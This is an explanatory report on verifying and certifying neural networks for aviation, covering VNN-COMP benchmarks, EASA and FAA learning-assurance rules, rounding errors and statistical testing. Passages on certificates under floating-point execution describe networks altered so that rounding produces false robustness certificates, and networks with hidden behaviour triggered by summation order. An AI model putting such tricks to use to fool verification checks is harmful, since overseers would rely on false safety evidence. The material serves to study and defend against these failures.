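A proof about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft should establish where the aircraft can go, not just that the output is stable near one picture. This requires a picture for every position, which researchers obtained from a generative model with four inputs: the distance p from the centre line, the heading error θ, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generative model and the steering network as a single network.

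This approach comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a paper from Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford. The group analysed the closed loop over time and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, for every image the generator can produce.

The contest's LinearizeNN benchmark uses the same network for a more limited purpose. For each small region of inputs x, the specification requires the steering output f(x) to stay close to a linear formula:

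Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u.

Suppose that in one region the formula is −0.7p − 0.4θ, with an allowed error of 1° either way, and that negative values steer left. If the aircraft is 3 m right of the centre line (p = 3) and pointing straight ahead (θ = 0), the formula gives −2.1°. The actual command is then between −3.1° and −1.1°, so the aircraft steers left, back towards the line. An analysis of the aircraft's movement can use the formula and its error band in place of the network.

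Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 problems, finding that 59 specifications hold and one fails. Eight proved that the 59 hold, while the ninth, SobolBox, relied on sampling for its positive answers. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into smaller ones, proved 14. Because there are only four inputs, splitting their ranges works as well here as it does for collision avoidance.

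As with other generative models, the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can produce. This generator has only two numbers to represent everything about the scene except the aircraft's position. The closed-loop result also depends on the model of how the aircraft responds to steering.

If a scene is simple enough, geometry can replace the learned generator. NNLander-VeriF, a framework for verifying vision-based landing, represents the perspective formula for a runway as network layers with fixed weights and connects them to the controller. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) cites that framework and applies geometric models to position estimates. But the formula describes an idealised runway, without the worn paint, tyre marks and surrounding roads that a real camera would capture.

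### Predicting component wear

Remaining useful life is the time until a part such as a bearing, a pump or an engine needs repair or replacement. A good prediction lets an airline service parts when they need it instead of at fixed intervals. Collins Aerospace contributed three convolutional networks that make such predictions. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and each takes 400 to 800 readings from several sensors at successive times and returns one number.

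The benchmark has three types of specification. In words, one of each might be:

- Robustness: if up to 16 readings change by as much as 40%, the predicted life stays within a set distance of the original prediction.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift by up to 20% in the direction that indicates more wear, the predicted life does not increase.
- If-then: if vibration is high throughout the window, the predicted life is below 50 hours.

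The robustness specifications change between 2 and 16 readings by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity specifications use shifts of 5% to 20%. Both start from an example in the test data. The if-then specifications do not use an example, because they define the acceptable predictions for whole ranges of readings.

Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. CORA also proved 45 but found no counterexamples. The 17 counterexamples are hard to interpret because the contest's totals do not separate the three types. A 40% change in 16 readings may come from a sensor fault, which should hardly affect the prediction, or from real damage, which should change it. A counterexample to robustness at that size is therefore not necessarily a defect, although a counterexample to a well-chosen if-then specification would be.

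The specifications could also better reflect the consequences of errors. Overestimating a part's remaining life may leave a worn part in service, while underestimating it only wastes some of that life. A limit only on how far the prediction can rise would address the dangerous error and still allow underestimates. Sensor drift deserves its own specification. A drifting sensor shifts all its readings in the window together, so a single unknown can describe the shift even if it affects more than 16 readings.

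### A detector with 1.2 million inputs

Collins Aerospace's second benchmark is a perception network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, which matches a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. It is apparently the detector that Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue*, a version of YOLO that detects people in open water. The detector's specifications require it to be robust to changes in the pixels around each object. Kirov and colleagues suggest that more meaningful changes, such as turning a life jacket from red to blue, may become possible, but this would first require identifying exactly which pixels belong to the jacket.

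In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each found counterexamples to all six specifications. NNV found counterexamples to two, and no tool proved any. The results show that the detector is fragile under these changes, but they are little evidence of what verifiers can do at this size, because an attack can find counterexamples without computing any bounds. α,β-CROWN did prove most specifications for the contest's smaller YOLO network, which has about 1/150 as many inputs.

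*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) already lists a Collins network of the same size. The benchmark would test progress better if it also included changes small enough for the detector to withstand, so that verifiers had cases where they could prove robustness.

### Why sensor readings allow stronger specifications

Specifications for sensor data can state directly which outputs are acceptable, because an engineer who knows a pump can say what a high temperature implies about its remaining life. Single pixels can't be interpreted this way to tell whether an aircraft is present, so specifications for images usually start from a labelled image and require the network to give that same label to similar images.

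A network that always predicts 100 hours of remaining life passes every robustness test, as does a classifier that gives every image the same label. The network also passes every monotonicity test that only forbids an increase in the prediction. But it fails the if-then specification above, which requires a prediction below 50 hours when vibration is high.

A handful of if-then specifications still leaves most combinations of 400 readings uncovered, so the wear benchmark sensibly includes local specifications as well.

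The taxiing proofs show that engineers can write functional specifications for networks that take camera images. If a generator or a formula produces the image from a position and angle, an engineer can specify which steering commands would be wrong there. For landing, the LARD approach limits already define the range of positions, and the specification would require the network's error to stay within what the aircraft can tolerate at each distance. A proof would still need a model of the camera's view that engineers have checked against real approaches.

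## What do aviation authorities require before a neural network may fly?

An aviation authority approves a neural network only as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. The manufacturer has to show that every part of that product, including the software, is fit for its purpose. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the decision in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes it in the United States. Both accept the international standard DO-178C for software. Its methods were designed for programs that people write from requirements, and neither authority has finished adapting them to programs that learn from data.

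### The route for ordinary software

Engineers first work out what could happen if a function failed. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence DO-178C requires.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | every statement, every decision and each condition within a decision |
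| B | hazardous, such as fatal injury to a few people on board | 69 | every statement and every decision |
| C | major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 | no minimum |

(DAL E covers failures with no effect on safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it.)

A requirement might be to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers break it down into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At DAL A to C, every piece of code must trace back to a low-level requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, mainly to find behaviour that isn't in the requirements. If no test runs a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does not belong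 in the program.

### Which steps fail when behaviour is learned

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), a conference paper by engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the difficulties of certification. Tracing fails because nobody can say which requirement a given weight implements. An ACAS Xu advisory, for example, depends on thousands of weights at once.

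Coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve with a neural network. The network's code consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply a function such as ReLU, so a single input can run all of it. Tests can therefore reach 100% coverage without detecting odd behaviour caused by the weights. In a presentation, Collins Aerospace (2023) added that coverage also cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data, and called the tracing objectives "irrelevant" to learned models.

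Requirements are also hard to write, at least for networks that process images. There is no exact definition of what a person on a taxiway looks like, so labelled pictures have to serve as part of the requirements, and any case missing from the pictures is in effect missing from the requirements.

These failures matter less at DAL D, where DO-178C requires neither a minimum level of coverage nor tracing of code to low-level requirements. Developers must still show that the software meets its high-level requirements, which they can do for a network with black-box tests. At DAL C and above, they need a substitute for the missing coverage and tracing.

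### EASA's levels and the operational design domain

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide the work with people. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels, to which one can attach examples:

- Level 0 gathers or analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person, as a traffic detector does when it alerts the pilot.
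- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. It could steer a taxiing aircraft while the pilot watches.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time, like a delivery drone that nobody is monitoring.

The AI level and the DAL measure different things. A traffic detector that only assists the pilot can still be DAL C, because failing to detect an aircraft has serious consequences.

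At every level, the developer must define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the network has to work. The limits on distance, slope, roll and weather in the LARD runway dataset are a simple example. As a specification, the ODD is the set X that a proof would ideally cover, but existing proofs for camera images cover only a small part of it.

### Learning assurance, step by step

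EASA calls its substitute for the missing steps learning assurance. The aim is to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the network performs as required and copes with new inputs. Software engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, turned this into a W by adding a second V for data and training. For a runway detector, the process would go roughly as follows:

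1. The developers state what the detector must find and how accurately, and define its ODD.
2. They collect and label pictures, and check that these are accurate, complete and representative of the ODD. This might reveal that there are hardly any wet runways at dusk.
3. They train the network and record the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can trace the finished model to its origins.
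4. They measure its performance on pictures kept out of training, put a number on how much worse it could do on new ones, and examine its robustness to noise and bad conditions.
5. They convert the network into a program for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. They test it on that computer and within the whole system. If the hardware or software platform changes later, they must work out which of these steps to repeat.

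The number in step 4 is a generalisation bound. With 10,000 independent test pictures, for instance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This assumes new pictures come from the same distribution as the test pictures. The bound could be good enough for an advisory tool, but it is far too coarse for a function that is allowed to fail only once in many millions of flights.

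EASA also requires explanations suited to their audience. Engineers and auditors need to understand why the model behaves as it does, while a pilot needs to know how far to trust an output. The system must record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

The objectives are much clearer than the ways to meet them. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to look for concrete methods. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis produced its final report, which EASA introduces in its *Artificial Intelligence* announcement.

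Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that at first EASA will accept only networks trained offline (before the flight) by supervised learning (from labelled examples), and none at DAL A or B.

### From guidance to rules

Learning assurance comes from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance, not law. EASA can apply them to a product through special conditions agreed with the applicant. Binding rules are coming because the EU's AI Act requires trustworthy AI in high-risk uses, and EASA has to bring those requirements into aviation law.

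EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that should work across aviation and maintain the current level of safety. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

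A second proposal will fit this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to the announcement of the first proposal reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote in September. Until both proposals are law, a manufacturer has to negotiate case by case what evidence it must provide.

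The guidance has meanwhile advanced further than the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the last one planned under its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic, and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

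Reinforcement learning does not fit the six steps well, because the network generates its own training data by acting in a simulator. There is no set of labelled examples to check for completeness, and faults in the simulator replace faults in the data as a source of error. The draft opens a discussion about such systems but does not commit EASA to approving any.

### The joint standard

DO-178C applies in both the United States and Europe because an international committee wrote it and both authorities adopted it. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a common standard for machine learning. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), listed the industry's concerns about existing standards. The standard has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324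 at EUROCAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* follows the W-shaped development process. It groups the network with the processing of its inputs and outputs into a "machine learning constituent" that developers verify as one unit. DO-178C then applies to the resulting code as usual. According to 2025 slides for an FAA meeting, the first issue is limited to supervised networks that do not change in service, up to development assurance level (DAL) C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for the stricter levels, A and B.

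In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and as of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The target for the worked use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, which is also the target for a study of what reinforcement learning would need.

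Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about the delayed standard is whether it will arrive in time to support the new rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product.

### The FAA and the low-criticality route

The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's proposed rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA says that applicants should use existing processes wherever these work, and that new methods should come out of real projects. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Only learned systems are eligible for early approvals. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers.

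In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input does
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

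The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace tried this approach with Recommended Cruise Level, a tool that suggests an altitude to the pilot, and classified it as DAL D. In the tool, a small neural network replaces a compute-heavy algorithm. Collins sent the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the data and training process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on an issue paper, a document that records which evidence will satisfy the rules for a novel design.

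This was a good first case because the DAL is low and engineers can presumably check the network's output for any input against that of the original algorithm. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has no such exact reference.

The case for starting small is that authorities and companies can learn from real evidence at little risk. But a low DAL often depends on the pilot noticing bad advice, and EASA's September paper warns that people may trust a system too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Bad advice about cruise levels poses little danger, since a poor altitude mostly wastes fuel and an air traffic controller normally has to clear the climb. A traffic detector's errors can be more dangerous, because the pilot can check a false alarm by looking out of the window but gets no alert to check if the detector misses an aircraft.

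Experience at DAL D may also be of limited use at higher levels. DAL D omits the steps that fail for neural networks, so success there does not show how to replace them at DAL C. A few years of uneventful service also could not establish the extremely low failure rates that DAL A requires.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let developers lower a network's DAL solely because the network is a minor part of a larger system, and that the FAA gave Collins no such reduction.

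Another objection is cost, because an issue paper settles the evidence for only one project and the company may have to argue its case again in Europe. AIA, the association of American aerospace manufacturers, wants authorities to recognise each other's findings and warns that any regulator that moves too quickly on its own will make the rules harder to reconcile. That criticism applies to EASA's early rules at least as much as to the FAA's case-by-case approach.

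Higher levels are still a research topic. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), written by researchers at GE, starts from the Overarching Properties instead of DO-178C's long list of objectives. The developer argues that the stated intent is right, that the system fulfils it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The last claim is the hardest to support for a neural network, because the developer must rule out unintended behaviour without tracing or coverage.

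### Has an authority approved one yet?

Among publicly known projects, Daedalean's traffic detector came closest to certification. It uses a neural network to find aircraft and other hazards in camera images and alerts the pilot. Daedalean aims to certify both the aeroplane version, called PilotEye, and a helicopter version to DAL C.

Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025 as the expected approval date. In June 2025 the trade magazine AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company now expected approval by the end of the year. In October, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no safety-critical AI technology had yet received approval for civil aviation.

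Another candidate for the first AI approval was the runway-overrun warning system, which alerts the crew when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). But the article isn't evidence that EASA approved a neural network, because it says only that the system uses "predictive algorithms", which could mean an ordinary calculation from speed, height and runway length.

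As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced the approval of a neural network for a safety-critical function in a civil aircraft. EASA's September paper is consistent with this, since its list of recent AI work contains guidance, research and a proposed rule but no approved product. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppliers don't have to disclose publicly what is inside their equipment. For Collins's cruise-level network, the public record shows an agreed way to demonstrate compliance at DAL D, but not yet an approved product.

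### Where formal methods enter

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proofs about ordinary software. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, has let developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided the method is sound. A company that relies on a tool's proofs instead of tests must normally also qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the purpose.

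*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a 2023 joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, describes formal methods as a promising way to meet some learning-assurance objectives, particularly those on stability and robustness. As a research report, it doesn't bind applicants or oblige EASA to accept a proof.

The published accounts of these frameworks mention formal methods for neural networks without requiring them, and no authority has yet accepted them for general use, as DO-333 has been. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that such methods "are being explored as acceptable means of compliance", alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests. They mention robustness guarantees as one kind of analysis that could support a claim about new inputs. EASA's summary of September 2026 lists robustness testing but does not mention proofs. An applicant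 can still offer a certificate as evidence and ask the authority to accept it for one product.

The FAA does not mention certificates, but they may suit its approach. They describe a finished network, which the FAA wants examined more closely. The FAA also asks about sensitivity, which a Lipschitz constant or a certified radius bounds directly. For a network that recommends altitudes from a few inputs, a verifier might prove that a 1% error in the aircraft's weight never changes the recommendation by more than 2,000 feet anywhere in the ODD.

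However, the strongest proofs are about networks that the authorities are not yet ready to consider. Collision-avoidance networks are small enough to verify completely, but a wrong turn can cause a collision, so their DAL would probably be A or B. EASA excludes those levels for now, and the first issue of ED-324 will not cover them. Daedalean's detector falls within the permitted levels, but networks that process camera images are still hard to verify.

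## Does a certificate still hold for the system in use?

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function. The system in use is a program on a particular chip, and its outputs can differ from that function's, so a correct theorem may not hold for the system. Most verifiers assume real arithmetic, with unlimited digits, but computers round. Engineers may also compress or recompile a network after certifying it. Verifiers also contain bugs, which can lead them to issue false certificates.

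### How rounding breaks a proof

Many networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. The computer rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. Going from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If this were a network's margin, the network would classify the input correctly on a computer that used the second order and produce a tie on one that used the first.

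Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. They searched for inputs almost exactly ε from a change of class, where a complete verifier leaves no margin for error. Lipschitz certificates do leave a margin, because they overestimate how fast the output can change, and this margin might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions.

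The slack was enough in practice for three ordinary networks. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In float32, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,001.23 becomes 1,000,001.25, and subtracting the million leaves 1.25 instead of 1.23. The output layer's sums add more rounding errors.

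The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classifies differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

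The main danger is therefore a network from an untrusted source. Rounding is probably a small risk for a company that trains its own float32 network and certifies it at the usual radii. The risk is greater for a downloaded network, because someone may have altered it in a way that a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot detect.

### When the deployed network is a different one

A compiler may merge or reorder a network's operations, and some runtimes replace extremely small numbers with zero. Murray reports that Szász and colleagues have built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular summation order or number format triggers. They conclude that the full-precision network is the wrong target for verification.

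Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer digits, changes them far more than float32 rounding does. If weights between −1 and 1 are stored in 8 bits, the possible values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight can move by 0.004. Float32 rounding moves it by less than a ten-millionth. The quantised network needs its own certificate, or a bound on how much its outputs differ from the original's. If no class score changes by more than η anywhere in the perturbation set, the margin changes by at most 2η. A proof that the original margin is at least 0.35 therefore carries over if η is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2. Some verifiers compute bounds like η, though Murray notes that they too assume real arithmetic.

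### Finding bugs in verifiers

False proofs are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer to most hard specifications. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recall that the verifier Marabou reported proofs for a whole vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2023. No other tool had a counterexample, but the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's untested proofs for the same benchmark in 2026 deserve similar suspicion.

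Zhou and colleagues therefore built specifications that they knew to be false. They chose a point in the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while withstanding attacks everywhere else. They reused the attacks from the last 300 training rounds so that the network would stay resistant to them. In the two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs. After discarding every counterexample that strong attacks could find, they had 206 left in 26 small networks.

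Three verifiers accepted some of these false specifications as proven. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each accepted 10 of the 20 that involved average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated each block as starting where the previous one ends, a bug its developers have since fixed. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 false specifications, for reasons that remain unknown.

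VNN-COMP has adopted a benchmark based on this work. Kaulen and colleagues state that every specification in the 2025 version was false, so a tool could have avoided all errors simply by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version mixes true and false ones. Ladner and colleagues list the following errors for the regular track:

| Verifier | Wrong results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
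|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | most benchmarks it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

NeuralSAT's 94 errors may not all be false proofs, because the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. On safeNLP, even SuperSimple's basic attack found all 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT supplied 573 valid ones and received 86 penalties, for a total of 659, so most of those penalties were probably for counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. The same inference doesn't apply to the eight errors on SoundnessBench, where SuperSimple's attack found nothing. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT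 would have finished third instead of fourth.

The answers in SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, depend on whether an output reaches exactly 1, so rounding may explain some of the errors there. But its networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so the benchmark could not have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a counterexample to violate the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a specification says that 1.00001 − x must be positive whenever x ≤ 1. This is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would be allowed as a counterexample, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

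Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the outputs violate the required property without any tolerance, the counterexample overrules any proof. If they violate it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases still depend on how ONNX Runtime rounds.

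### Verified certifiers and allowances for rounding

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Besides the bug that made Lipschitz constants far too small, they found that an earlier certifier approved any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius. Such an input has no leading class, so a tiny change can alter the answer. An attacker can find such inputs by gradient search. The earlier certifier also estimated the layers' norms with a method that approaches the true value from below, which can make the Lipschitz constant too small.

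The Dafny proof rules out all of these faults, but Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Computing with exact fractions is also slow, and Murray reports that the norm of one CIFAR-10 layer took tens of hours. The proof still assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic, the same assumption that the altered networks exploited.

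Murray closes this gap with an allowance for rounding. A float32 network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and requires

m(x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

Here m(x) is the margin that the float32 network computes at the original input x, E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₁ bounds that effect everywhere within the radius. Subtracting E₀ from m(x) gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting Lε as well gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other input within the radius, and also subtracting E₁ gives a lower bound on the computed margin there.

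| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified accuracy, real arithmetic | Certified accuracy, float32 | Certified accuracy, float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how much the float32 values differed, which gives smaller allowances than assuming the worst case. The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the allowance grows with the size of the whole input, which is 207 times the radius there. On a set of handwritten characters where the input is only 35 times the radius, a network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point.

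The method rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing on the altered networks. It takes milliseconds per image, after a one-off calculation of about 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. But it certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. The theory has a computer-checked proof, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program that could contain bugs. Murray leaves to future work a certifier that has verified code and also allows for rounding.

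### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead output a proof for a small, separate program to check. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain branch and bound, the proof would contain the split at x₁ = x₂ and, for the half where x₁ < x₂, the multiplier β = 1. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the box and that this β gives the bound of 1.4, without repeating the search for β. A bug in the verifier would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate, and users would only have to trust the checker.

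Hard problems can need a huge number of branches, and each one makes the record longer. The proof would still describe the network in real arithmetic unless the checker allowed for rounding. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

### When can statistics replace proof?

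Testing the deployed system avoids these problems, because every trial includes the real program and its rounding. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound p with 95% confidence, find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule already used for language models.

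Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets this target by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system running day and night, or a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count. The hours are also not fully independent, since all aircraft with the same network may make the same mistake in the same kind of fog. Developers of ordinary flight software don't establish such rates by testing, which is one reason DO-178C concentrates on how they build and check the software.

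In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose statistical certification for AI regulation. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then show that the system stays below that limit using two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the network's internals. Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require safety without specifying how much failure is acceptable. Requiring an authority to publish a limit is the best part of their proposal, and it would be useful whatever method the developer used.

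Their example is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They describe the procedure but report no measurements. RoMA randomly alters an image many times and each time records the highest score for any wrong class. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted distribution to estimate how often a wrong class would score highest. gRoMA averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin of error.

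At a limit of 10⁻⁹, the estimate depends on the normal curve about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. Suppose one altered image in a million fails for some unrelated reason. A sample of 10,000 would miss this failure 99% of the time and could still pass the test for normality, although the true failure rate is a thousand times the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also cite a test on text in which RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes but 1.7 million times the limit.

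gRoMA's margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

images for a margin t at confidence 1 − α. With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Processing that many images at a million per second would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Simply counting failures would need 4.6 billion clean trials at the same confidence.

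The procedure also measures the wrong quantity. The limit is a rate per hour, but the tools estimate a rate per altered image, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. More seriously, gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in unaltered images could still get a perfect score.

If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until the scores are, and flagging the conditions left out. Narrowing them at this point undermines the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to fix the conditions in advance. The excluded conditions could also be the ones in which the system fails.

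Statistical testing can replace proof when the reliability target is modest, the trials resemble real use, someone can recognise each failure, and nobody is deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 decisions, 30,000 trials without a failure are enough.

If attackers are a concern, an evaluator can combine sampling with proof by drawing inputs at random and certifying each one. If all 3,000 of 3,000 inputs receive a certificate, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs from the same source would fail to get one. Sampling accounts for the variation in inputs, and the proofs cover any change an attacker makes to them within the radius, provided that the certificates allow for rounding in the deployed program.
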